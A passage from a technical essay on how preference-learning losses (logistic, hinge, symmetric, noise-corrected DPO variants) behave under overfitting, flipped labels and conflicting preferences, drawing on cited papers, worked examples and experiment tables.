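All of this describes the minimum of the loss, but real training stops before reaching it. With a step size of 1, the logistic loss moves a single one-sided pair from z = 0 to about 2.3 after 10 steps, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000, so each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3. This slow growth keeps z finite but doesn't make it accurate. If the true preference is 0.8, the correct value is 1.39, which training passes on the fourth step. Adam, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used in their three-response experiment, also partly cancels the slowdown by rescaling each step.

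They suggest that reinforcement learning on a separate reward model may be more robust than DPO because the reward model is underfitted. Its scores stay finite when the loss would push them to infinity, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. Developers can also regularise the reward model. Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights, and tuned the penalty to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. For a one-sided pair, adding just 0.05z² to the logistic loss moves the minimum from infinity to about 1.6. Label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, also keeps the minimum finite. Developers can stop training early with either method, but with a separate reward model they can also raise β after seeing how large the scores have become.

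Another reply is that a network's score for one response isn't independent of its scores for others. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts, each with a long answer, a short answer and a single label, and raters chose the long answer 80% of the time. If the score depended only on length, and the difference in length was always the same, the logistic fit would give the long answer a lead of 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% chance of winning, even though each pair was compared only once.

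This works only if the model can't also fit the exceptions. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a linear classifier with d weights can almost always separate n randomly labelled points when n is well below 2d. A reward model with a trainable final layer of 4,096 weights, a common size for language models with about 8 billion parameters, could therefore fit several thousand comparisons perfectly even if their labels were random. A dataset of 64,000 comparisons, like the one Zhao and colleagues used, is too large for that layer to memorise, but training all of the network's layers gives the model far more capacity.

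### The largest-margin solution

For linear models on separable data, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on the logistic loss makes the weights grow like the logarithm of the number of steps, while their direction approaches that of the largest-margin solution. That solution is the shortest weight vector that gives every comparison a z of at least 1. A support vector machine, which uses the hinge loss, is designed to find the same solution.

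This happens because, once every z is large, a comparison's weight in the gradient is close to exp(−z), so the comparisons with the smallest z dominate. Training keeps increasing those z values until the hardest comparisons' z values all grow together. The exponential loss has nearly the same gradient at large z and ends up in the same direction, even though the two losses give different results on data that aren't separable. The theorem allows nonconvex losses, but it requires a slope that doesn't vanish on badly misordered pairs, which excludes the Savage and sigmoid losses. It also doesn't cover Adam, which reached a different solution in Soudry and colleagues' experiments.

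The largest-margin solution ranks the training pairs correctly, but it loses most of the information about how much evidence supports each preference. Suppose A beat B a hundred times and B beat C once. The hundred wins add a fixed 4.6, the logarithm of 100, to A's lead over B. Both leads keep growing by the same amount, so their ratio approaches 1. Raising β can cancel growth shared by all the scores, but it can't change that ratio.

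This growth also makes the validation loss hard to interpret. If the largest-margin solution misorders even one validation comparison, the loss on that comparison grows along with the weights, so the total validation loss eventually rises. Soudry and colleagues found this pattern in a network that classified small images. Between epochs (passes through the training data) 50 and 4,000, validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They recommend using the error rate to decide when to stop training. That advice suits a classifier, but a reward model that ranks responses better and gives worse probabilities may still be a worse target for reinforcement learning, because the optimal language model depends on the sizes of the score differences.

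### Overfitting after one epoch

Reward models for language models show a similar rise in loss, but much sooner. OpenAI researchers reported in 2022 that the test loss could get worse after a single epoch. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) attributes this to how the logistic loss behaves on items that are rarely compared.

In their example, three options have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. The 1,000 comparisons give a good estimate of the gap between the first two options. The single comparison puts the third option infinitely far below the first with probability 0.73, or infinitely far above it with probability 0.27. In the latter case, a model trained to maximise the estimated score settles on the third option, whose true score is 0.

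Zhu and colleagues prove that for any dataset size above 500 comparisons, there is a problem in which the fitted scores have an arbitrarily large excess loss with probability at least 0.09. In their construction, the first and third options are compared once on average, and the bound includes only cases where they are compared exactly once and the worse option wins. If the better option wins instead, its fitted score is infinite and so is the expected loss, because the true preference for it is only 0.73. Counting every case where the same option wins all of these comparisons raises the probability to about one half.

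Stopping early helps because a rarely compared option's score stays near zero early in training. After one step of gradient descent from equal scores, each option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, that difference is about +462 for the first option, −462 for the second and either +1 or −1 for the third. The first option therefore has the highest score whichever way the third option's single comparison went.

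Iterative data smoothing is meant to keep this benefit over many epochs. After each epoch, it replaces every label with a weighted average of the old label and the model's predicted probability, which had a weight of 0.7 in Zhu and colleagues' language model experiments. With that weight, if the model predicts 0.6 for a choice labelled 1, the next epoch uses a label of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. With suitable step sizes, the score difference for a frequently compared pair reaches the observed preference before the label has changed much, while the label for a rare pair drifts towards one half before the scores have moved.

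The method still works only if training stops in time. Zhu and colleagues prove that their equations for a single pair have only one equilibrium, where the scores are equal and the label is one half. With unlimited training, the algorithm would therefore erase even well-supported preferences, so the guarantee covers only an intermediate period of training.

To test smoothing on language models, they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and used it to label comparisons from a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on those labels. The test loss began to rise after one or two epochs with ordinary cross-entropy, but with smoothing it kept falling until it levelled off.

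They then trained a 125-million-parameter language model against each kind of reward model, using the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss for each. With the ordinary reward model, the true reward started to fall within a few thousand steps, while with the smoothed one it kept rising. Smoothing therefore did better than early stopping alone. However, the implementation also went back to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, which makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the new labels. The true reward was also computed by another reward model, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors in human preference data may contribute to the problem.

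More recently, Afsharrad and colleagues (2026) trained their reward models for eight epochs instead of stopping after one, and kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. Their ordinary Bradley-Terry model made 433 errors on RewardBench, scoring the wrong response higher by 3.8 on average and by as much as 20. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 20 means odds of about 500 million to one that the higher-scoring response is preferred. Their model with learned thresholds made 282 errors, none by more than 2.5. Its scores may be on a smaller scale, so the drop in the number of errors is easier to interpret than the drop in their size.

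### Graded labels have the same problem

Recording how strongly raters prefer a response doesn't stop scores from growing without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues use a method that learns thresholds between the grades of preference. They prove that if some scores and thresholds put every training comparison in the interval for its grade, multiplying them all by the same number above 1 lowers the loss. Repeating this brings the loss as close to zero as desired, so no finite scores and thresholds minimise it. When they trained without regularisation, both the scores and the thresholds kept growing.

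They add a penalty on the squared thresholds and say it ensures a finite solution, but in general it doesn't, because the intervals for the strongest grades have no outer limit. If a rater marks A as "significantly better" than B, the loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, even with every threshold fixed. The penalty does work for the intermediate grades, because the score difference has to stay between two thresholds. In their experiments, scores remained stable with the penalty, but those runs had shared parameters and a fixed number of epochs, which also limit how far scores can grow. A guarantee would require a penalty on the scores or on the network's weights as well. Afsharrad and colleagues tried weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights during training, and found it didn't improve their results.

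## What happens when some of the labels are wrong?

A rater may misread a response, click the wrong button or hurry, so that the dataset records the worse response as the preferred one. The standard model of such mistakes assumes that every label flips with the same probability e, which is below one half. If people truly prefer response A to B with probability p, the share of labels that favour A is

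(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

If each label is flipped with probability e = 0.2, a true preference of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.7 becomes 0.62. A strictly proper loss recovers the probability in the data, so it returns these shrunken values. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves this for DPO. No pair's majority changes, because 1 − 2e is positive, but the score differences get smaller. Under the logistic loss they fall from 2.20 to 1.05 and from 0.85 to 0.49. Even if everybody prefers A, the difference can't exceed log((1 − e)/e), which is 1.39 here.

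Because this compression is uneven, true score differences that add up no longer do so after flips. In the earlier example with four responses and uneven data, training with the logistic loss ranked all four correctly. With 20% of labels flipped and unlimited data, it scores A about 0.7 below B, although A is slightly better. Random flips can therefore change the order of a single set of scores fitted to all pairs, even when they don't change the majority on any pair.

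Liang and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of preference labels are noisy, meaning incorrect or ambiguous. *PORT* (2026) cites their paper for the same range but describes it as the share of labels with errors, which is a stronger claim.

### Why accuracy falls

If each label is flipped with probability e, the gap between the two sides of a vote is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so finding the majority takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons. That is 1.6 times as many at e = 0.1, 6 times at 0.3 and 25 times at 0.4. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fitted rewards to 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, of which 33.6% differed from the noiseless labels. The scaling trend found with noiseless labels persisted, but the paper's theory predicts it only with more comparisons. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*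 (Im and Li) studies losses that include DPO, IPO and SLiC after a limited number of training steps instead of at convergence.

A large network can also memorise flipped labels. When a pair's only label is wrong, the logistic loss keeps pushing the score difference z in the wrong direction, and a flipped pair at z = −4 gets 55 times the weight of a correctly labelled pair at z = 4. If many labels apply to the same score difference, the pushes from correct and flipped labels balance at the compressed value above. But a flipped pair has its own wording, so the network may instead learn something specific to that pair.

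In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), Wu, Xie and colleagues flipped 10% or 30% of the labels and found that DPO moved away from the reference model more slowly over one epoch and reached lower rewards. With 40% of the labels flipped, lowering β didn't bring performance back to the level reached with clean labels.

### Two corrections to cross-entropy

Write L(z) for the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−z)). Label smoothing mixes in the loss for the opposite label. Eric Mitchell proposed it for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO, or cDPO. Because L(−z) = L(z) + z, the mixture simplifies:

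(1 − e)L(z) + eL(−z) = L(z) + ez

With label smoothing, the loss on a pair with one label is lowest where σ(z) = 1 − e. The score difference z therefore has a finite target of log((1 − e)/e), which is 2.2 at e = 0.1, and training pulls z back if it goes further. This prevents infinite scores, but it doesn't correct for the flipped labels. The flips already move the preference probability toward 0.5, and smoothing moves it again by the same formula. With e = 0.2, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74 in the data and 0.64 in the fitted model.

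Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, instead look for a loss L* whose average over random flips equals the clean loss:

(1 − e)L*(z) + eL*(−z) = L(z)

The same equation must hold with z and −z exchanged. Solving the two together gives

L*(z) = [(1 − e)L(z) − eL(−z)] / (1 − 2e) = L(z) − ez/(1 − 2e)

Smoothing adds a multiple of z to the loss, whereas this correction, called rDPO, subtracts a multiple of z. If a share s of the labels favours A, the fitted probability is (s − e)/(1 − 2e). With e = 0.2, a share of 0.74 gives the original probability of 0.9.

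The correction makes the loss unbounded below. Even a pair that the model already orders correctly keeps a weight of at least e/(1 − 2e), which is 0.33 at e = 0.2 and 2 at e = 0.4. The fitted probability reaches 1 once s reaches 1 − e. With ten raters and e = 0.2, A's lead becomes infinite if it gets at least eight votes. If the true preference is 0.9, this happens about half the time. With the ordinary logistic loss, the lead is infinite only if A gets all ten votes, which happens 5% of the time. Overestimating e can also make the score infinite, even with unlimited data. For example, this happens if the true preference is 0.9 and the developer sets e to 0.2 when it is really 0.1.

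The correction also increases the variance of the loss. For a pair with a given true label, random flips give the corrected loss a standard deviation of √(e(1 − e)) × |z|/(1 − 2e), which is 0.38|z| at e = 0.1 and 2.4|z| at e = 0.4. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note that leaving out the division by 1 − 2e keeps the variance bounded and doesn't move the minimum. But it also shrinks the differences in loss between good and bad scores, so it doesn't reduce the number of comparisons needed. Their bound requires about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels.

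On the way to their loss they consider a third option, which puts the flips into the predicted probability:

−log((1 − 2e)σ(z) + e)

Another option is to include the flip rate e in the model's predicted probability and take the cross-entropy for the label the rater actually recorded. The minimum of this loss is at the true p, even though its average over flips isn't the clean loss, which some have raised as an objection. The loss never exceeds −log e, but it isn't convex. Christiano and colleagues used this form in 2017, assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which is a flip rate of 5%.

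The table compares these losses at e = 0.2, with the sigmoid loss for reference.

| Loss | Prediction when p = 0.9 | Slope at z = −4 | z = 0 | z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.74 | −0.98 | −0.50 | −0.02 |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | 0.64 | −0.78 | −0.30 | +0.18 |
| Unbiased correction (rDPO) | 0.90 | −1.32 | −0.83 | −0.35 |
| Flips in the prediction | 0.90 | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.01 |
| Sigmoid | tends to 1 | −0.02 | −0.25 | −0.02 |

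Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 steps the average reward was 0.99 with rDPO, 0.90 with SLiC, 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with cDPO and 0.82 with IPO. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) flipped 40% of the labels in a multilingual dialogue dataset and found no advantage for rDPO over DPO. Its win rate was 57.4% against DPO's 58.0% on an 8-billion-parameter model, and 59.9% against 60.2% on a 12-billion-parameter one.

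### Symmetric losses

For a symmetric loss φ, with φ(z) + φ(−z) = K, the expected value under random flips is

(1 − e)φ(z) + eφ(−z) = (1 − e)φ(z) + e(K − φ(z)) = (1 − 2e)φ(z) + eK

Flips multiply the expected loss for every pair by the same positive number and add the same constant, so the scores that minimize expected loss on clean labels also minimize it when some are flipped. This holds when responses share scores and when a network computes them, and it doesn't require knowing the flip rate e. In the four-response example with 20% flips, the ramp and sigmoid losses still put A above B. The proof concerns expected loss, so more data is still needed when labels are flipped.

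As shown earlier, symmetric losses can't recover p. The only convex ones are straight lines, such as the unhinged loss, because symmetry means φ(z) = K − φ(−z), so if φ is convex, it is also concave. The sigmoid and ramp losses aren't convex, and they give little or no weight to a badly misordered pair, whether the label or the model is wrong.

Nishimori and colleagues extend the guarantee to one-sided errors. Suppose raters tend to pick whichever response appears first, so they never err when it is the better one but err 40% of the time when it is worse. Swapping the two responses and reversing the label leaves the loss unchanged, so we can do this to half the pairs at random. If the original order had nothing to do with the responses' content, every pair then has the same flip rate of 20%, and the proof applies.

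Nishimori and colleagues claim more than this. One of their examples is an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality. Swapping can't remove that bias, because the annotator favours GPT-4's response in either position. Say 40% of people truly prefer GPT-4's response to some prompt, and 40% of the choices against it get recorded as choices for it. It then wins 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64% of the labels, with or without swapping. Most labels favour the response that most people like less, so a symmetric loss will rank the wrong response higher. Their lemma treats this case as a uniform flip rate of 24%, under which GPT-4's response would win only 45% of the labels. The lemma gets the average error rate right, but the proof requires that rate to be the same for every pair, and the errors here all fall on choices against GPT-4.

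### Symmetric losses in experiments

In their first experiment, which used the handwritten digits described earlier, Nishimori and colleagues flipped a share of the labels on 10,000 pairs and trained a small network on them for 100 epochs. They then measured how often the network gave the larger digit the higher score on 1,000 test pairs. The last column below gives the expected share of training labels that favour the larger digit, assuming all digits are equally common. It starts below 100% because the Bradley-Terry model sometimes favours the smaller digit.

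| Labels flipped | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid | Correct training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 92.2 | 91.2 | 91 |
| 10% | 80.8 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 88.9 | 83 |
| 20% | 73.9 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 85.6 | 75 |
| 30% | 66.2 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 80.9 | 67 |
| 40% | 58.3 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 70.8 | 68.8 | 58 |

With 30% of the labels flipped, the ramp loss is 16 points more accurate than the logistic loss, a gap far larger than the variation between the five runs. The logistic loss's accuracy stays close to the share of correct training labels, which is about what a model would score by copying the label of a similar training pair. Its low accuracy is therefore probably due to memorisation over 100 epochs rather than to where the logistic loss has its minimum. Stopping the logistic model early might have closed much of the gap, but the comparison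 doesn't test this.

They then trained Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct, a small language model, for one epoch on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets. Anthropic HH contains human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and the preferences in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4's ratings. The table shows the percentage of the trained model's responses that GPT-4o-mini judged more helpful than reference responses.

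| Loss | HH, no flips | HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the sigmoid loss beats DPO by 5.2 points on UltraFeedback, but it also leads by 3.0 points with no flips. Either the original labels contain errors, or the sigmoid loss helps for a reason unrelated to flips. On HH, the ramp loss does no better than DPO at 40% flips. The standard deviation over ten rounds of generating responses was mostly between one and two points. Flipping 40% of the labels lowers DPO's win rate by about 5 points on each dataset, whereas it lowered the logistic loss's ranking accuracy by 31.5 points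 in the digit experiment. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but training for a single epoch also leaves less opportunity to memorise.

In the paper's appendix, the formula for rDPO adds the flipped loss instead of subtracting it, which would make it a rescaled cDPO. If the code contains the same mistake, the rDPO experiment doesn't test the unbiased correction.

### Other losses that discount suspicious pairs

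The loss in *ROPO* is a weighted sum of the logistic and sigmoid losses. Nishimori and colleagues' experiments weighted the sigmoid part 14 times as heavily as the logistic part. With that setting, a pair at z = −4 has about 30% of the weight of a pair at zero, compared with 7% under the sigmoid loss alone and 196% under the logistic loss alone. The small logistic part keeps the weight from falling close to zero on pairs that the model gets badly wrong.

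Liang and colleagues' full method also drops the comparisons with the highest losses, retrains and repeats. They argue that the logistic loss is poorly suited to this filtering. If 60% of people prefer the better response and 30% of the labels are flipped, a model's predictions must be within 4 percentage points of the optimum to guarantee that a flipped pair has a higher loss than a clean one. When Liang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, the full method's win rate fell by at most 4% on two 7-billion-parameter models.

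Wu and colleagues' method, Dr. DPO, changes how the losses combine across pairs:

−β′ log(average of q^(1/β′))

Here q is σ(z), the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, and β′ is a new coefficient. A smaller β′ gives less weight to pairs with low q. The formula uses the reweighting of the data under which the model fits best, although Wu and colleagues describe it as optimising against the worst case. At β′ = 1 the loss is minus the logarithm of the average q, so over a full dataset it has the same minimum as the sigmoid loss. In practice the average covers only one batch, and with a single pair per batch the loss is ordinary DPO, because the logarithm cancels the power.

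Fujisawa and colleagues' Hölder-DPO uses

γq^(1+γ) − (1 + γ)q^γ

where γ is a positive constant. At γ = 1 this equals (1 − q)² − 1, the Savage loss minus a constant, so it recovers p. At their default of γ = 2 it is 2q³ − 3q², whose values at q and 1 − q always add up to −1. The default is therefore a symmetric loss, and the proof above covers it.

The Hölder-DPO paper presents its loss as the first alignment loss with the redescending property, meaning that a flipped pair's influence on the fitted model falls to zero as the model becomes more certain that the label is wrong. The sigmoid loss also has this property, since it weights each pair by q(1 − q), where q is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. Dr. DPO has it too when applied over a full dataset, although the paper lists it among the losses that lack it. One of the paper's experiments used batches of four pairs,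 which would make Dr. DPO behave more like DPO.

In the dialogue test with 40% flips, Hölder-DPO won 63.1% of comparisons on the 8-billion-parameter model, against 60.6% for Dr. DPO and 58.0% for DPO. The test didn't include the sigmoid or ramp loss. On film reviews with 40% flips, the average reward was 0.90 with the Savage loss (γ = 1) and 0.94 with a symmetric loss (γ = 2).

Several methods from 2026 estimate the reliability of each comparison instead of fixing a curve in advance. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns a function that weights each comparison. *RE-PO* estimates the probability that each label is right and, as *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes it, weights the recorded and reversed preferences accordingly. *PLC-DPO* adds a third possibility, that a pair carries no information about preference.

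*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) combines the ordinary loss on a ranking with the loss under the worst possible ranking. When there are only two responses and the model scores them in the labelled order, the worst ranking is the reverse, so the combined loss resembles label smoothing. The method helped most when the top of the ranking was badly corrupted.

### When errors depend on the pair

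Raters are more likely to confuse two similar responses than two very different ones, as Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge. If the flip rate varies between pairs, then under a symmetric loss the flips multiply each pair's expected loss by 1 − 2e, where e is that pair's flip rate. As long as every rate is below one half, the flips don't change which response the majority prefers, and the ramp and sigmoid losses can still reach the right order if one set of scores agrees with every majority. But the pairs with the highest flip rates get the least weight, so close comparisons become even harder to learn.

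When raters share a bias, the majority choice can be wrong. If most raters pick the longer response even when it is worse, no loss computed only from their choices can recover the better one. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested errors of this kind by flipping labels according to length, which created a bias towards shorter responses. Its method gives less weight to pairs whose score difference is fragile under small changes to the model. It ranked more test pairs correctly than other robust losses did. Such a method can help only if enough of the remaining data contradict the bias.

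### When a minority choice isn't an error

If 74% of labels favour A, it may be that 90% of people prefer A and a fifth of the labels are flipped, or that no labels are flipped and 26% of people prefer B. The labels are the same in both cases, so the choice of loss decides how the model treats the minority. The logistic loss leads the model to predict 74%, while the sigmoid loss pushes the prediction towards 100%, as if every choice of B were a mistake. How one score should combine the preferences of raters who want different things is a separate problem, but a bounded loss favours the majority by default.

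The same ambiguity affects estimates of how many labels are wrong. Hölder-DPO estimates the share of flipped labels by assuming that the true model gives them almost no probability. That is reasonable if people nearly always agree, but when they split 70 to 30, the minority's choices aren't that improbable. The estimate also depends on γ. When Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40% of the film-review labels, the estimate was 24% at γ = 2 and 41% at γ = 6.

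For Anthropic HH, with no added flips, the estimated share of wrong labels was about 25%. The pairs the method flagged often involved harmful requests where both responses gave the information, so the rater had to choose between two responses that should have been refusals. Removing the flagged pairs raised the win rates of every method tested, and DPO on the remaining data beat Hölder-DPO on the full dataset. GPT-4 judged those wins, so they show that removing the pairs made it easier to satisfy GPT-4's preferences, not that the removed labels were mistakes. Asking the same raters to judge some pairs again would help distinguish mistakes from real preferences, because raters should repeat a real preference more consistently than a careless error.

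## What does each loss settle on when no single score fits the preferences?

Suppose 55% of people think response A is the best of three and 45% think it is the worst, while 95% prefer B to C. Then A beats B 55% of the time and also beats C 55% of the time. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce all three rates. Odds multiply under that model, so odds of 1.22 for A over B and 19 for B over C would give odds of 23 for A over C, or 96% instead of 55%. Even unlimited data wouldn't remove this mismatch, and there are no randomly flipped labels to correct because every choice is sincere.

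### The nearest prediction that scores can make

With a strictly proper loss, the only part of the average loss that training can reduce is the divergence D(p, q) between the true probability p and the prediction q. Over a whole dataset, training therefore minimises

Σ (share of comparisons on the pair) × D(p, q)

over the predictions that some set of scores can produce. If one set of scores reproduces every p, it is the minimum for every strictly proper loss with that link. If none does, each loss picks the predictions that are closest in its own divergence, which is KL(p, q) for the logistic loss and proportional to (p − q)² for the squared loss.

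The table gives the result for each loss when all three pairs are equally common. The last three columns show the probabilities obtained by applying each loss's own link function to the score differences.

| Loss | B's lead over A | A's lead over C | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True preferences | | | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Logistic | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
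| Savage | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Exponential | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Squared | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Hinge | 0 | 1 | – | – | – |

The first four losses put B first, although most people prefer A to B. The hinge loss ties A and B, one point above C. Raising A's score from there lowers the A–B loss at a rate of 0.10 but raises the A–C loss at a rate of 0.45, because A's lead over C is already at the margin. Raising B's score increases the loss on both of its pairs, and lowering either score also increases the total loss.

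A loss that counts misordered comparisons ranks A first. In each round of three comparisons, the order A, B, C contradicts an average of 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.95 choices, while B, A, C contradicts 1.05. The ramp and sigmoid losses approach this count as the scores spread out, so they also favour A.

Because the losses fit different scores, they also produce different language models. With β at 0.1, the logistic fit multiplies the odds of B over A by about 80, the hinge fit leaves them unchanged, and a ramp fit multiplies the odds of A over B by at least 22,000.

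The losses divide differently when the preferences form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The logistic loss gives all three the same score, as it did in the earlier cycle of single comparisons, and so does the squared loss. The hinge loss is the same for any scores within one point of each other, because the three score differences around a cycle add up to zero. The ramp and sigmoid losses favour strict orders, but A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B do equally well, so the starting point or chance variation in the data determines which one training finds.

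### Why the logistic and squared losses rank by total wins

At the minimum of the logistic loss, the slope with respect to each response's score is zero. If all pairs are equally common, this means that for every response i

Σ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σ pᵢⱼ

where both sums run over the other responses j. The fit can get every individual pair wrong, but it gets each response's total win rate right. In the example, A's predicted wins are 0.39 + 0.71 = 1.10, and its true wins are 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10.

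A response with a higher score also has a higher predicted total, since it is predicted to do better both against each third response and in the direct comparison. The scores therefore follow the order of the true totals, which are 1.40 for B, 1.10 for A and 0.50 for C. Ranking by total wins is a voting rule called the Borda count.

The squared loss, which scores responses by their average win rate, gives the same order. Its condition is Σ (rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σ (2pᵢⱼ − 1).

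This doesn't hold for every convex loss. Suppose A beats B 61% of the time and C 70% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A wins both of its direct comparisons and has the most total wins (1.31 against B's 1.29). The logistic and squared losses put A first, but the exponential loss puts B first. Its slope grows steeply with the size of an error, so the minority who prefer C to A or B have a large influence, and more people prefer C to A (30%) than C to B (10%).

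Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the Borda result for cross-entropy, with or without a penalty on squared scores. They assume that data is unlimited, all pairs are equally common, and each response's score can be set independently. They study hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater was or which instructions they followed. In one example, a college-admissions chatbot learns to leave out information about grants for poorer students because most of its users are well off and prefer other content.

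### Which pairs people compare

The Borda result depends on which comparisons the developer collects. With only two of the three pairs in the data, the logistic loss can fit both exactly, and the order depends on which pair is missing:

| Missing pair | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.20 | 2.94 | 0 | B |
| A–C | 3.15 | 2.94 | 0 | A |
| B–C | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | A |

Each person's preferences stay the same from row to row. The training objective weights each pair's divergence by that pair's share of the comparisons, so choosing which pairs to compare has the same effect as reweighting the loss. The logistic and squared losses both put A first if the A–B pair is more than four times as common as each of the other pairs. The hinge loss puts A first if the A–B pair is more than 4.5 times as common.

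Often both responses in a pair come independently from the same language model. The logistic and squared losses then rank each response by its chance of beating a random response from that model. In our example, A comes first if C makes up less than one ninth of the model's responses, and B comes first otherwise. A developer who trains in rounds could therefore see the order flip. The first round might favour B, partly because B reliably beats C. If training then makes C rare, a reward model fitted to new pairs would favour A.

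Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Suppose a pool contains five versions of A, five of B and one C, all equally likely to appear. C's share is one eleventh, and the versions of A score highest. Adding a reworded copy of C raises its share to one sixth, and the versions of B then score above those of A. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show that regularised maximum likelihood, the standard method, is not robust to such approximate clones. They instead weight each response according to its similarity to the others, and prove that near-duplicates then have little effect on the learned reward.

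### Majority order or average support

Whether A or B should rank first is an old dispute in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences. A is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a direct vote. One argument for ranking A first is that when a model produces B, 55% of people would have preferred A. Another is that the choice between A and B shouldn't depend on how many versions of C someone generated.

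Raters can also manipulate the Borda count. If A's supporters all claimed to prefer C to B, B's total wins would fall from 1.40 to about 0.88, and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that standard preference learning gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

B, however, is the better compromise. Its average rank is 1.6, against 1.9 for A, and 45% of people consider A the worst of the three. The majority order treats a 55–45 split and a 95–5 split alike, and it can reverse when a few people change their minds. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) raise this last point in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, where they question whether majority consistency is desirable at all. If two groups hold opposed views, a majority rule has to switch completely from one group's view to the other's at 50%, where many applications would call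 for something in between.

Comparisons alone don't always determine which response has the higher average utility. Suppose B is worth 1 and C is worth 0 to 95% of people, with the values reversed for the rest, so B's average is 0.95. If A is worth 10 to its supporters, who are 55% of people, and −1 to everyone else, its average is 5.05. If it is worth 2 to its supporters and −10 to everyone else, its average is −3.4. People make the same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such data, however much there is. They also show that the Borda order matches the order of average utilities if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, with mild conditions on its shape. Majority preferences then agree with both orders, so the choice of rule matters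 mainly when some responses are more divisive than others.

### Learning how divisive a response is

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. One version uses a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the loss when a person prefers A to B is

−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is still cross-entropy, but with a richer model of choice. It can come as close as we like to all three probabilities in the example by giving A a very wide distribution centred slightly above the others. Ranking by the mean then puts A first. Ranking by a low percentile, the cautious option that the paper tests, puts A last.

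They tried this on the Anthropic HH dataset, where judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. They collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs when trained only on harmlessness labels, 52.4% when trained only on helpfulness labels, and 25.1% when trained on both. Using the first percentile of a learned distribution cut the 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

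In the original data, a model could often infer from the prompt which kind of judgement applied. To prevent this, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons for the opposite objective, which made the conflict sharper. The improvement came entirely from ranking responses cautiously, since ranking them by the same model's mean score favoured the harmful response in 32.1% of pairs.

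### When scores depend on shared features

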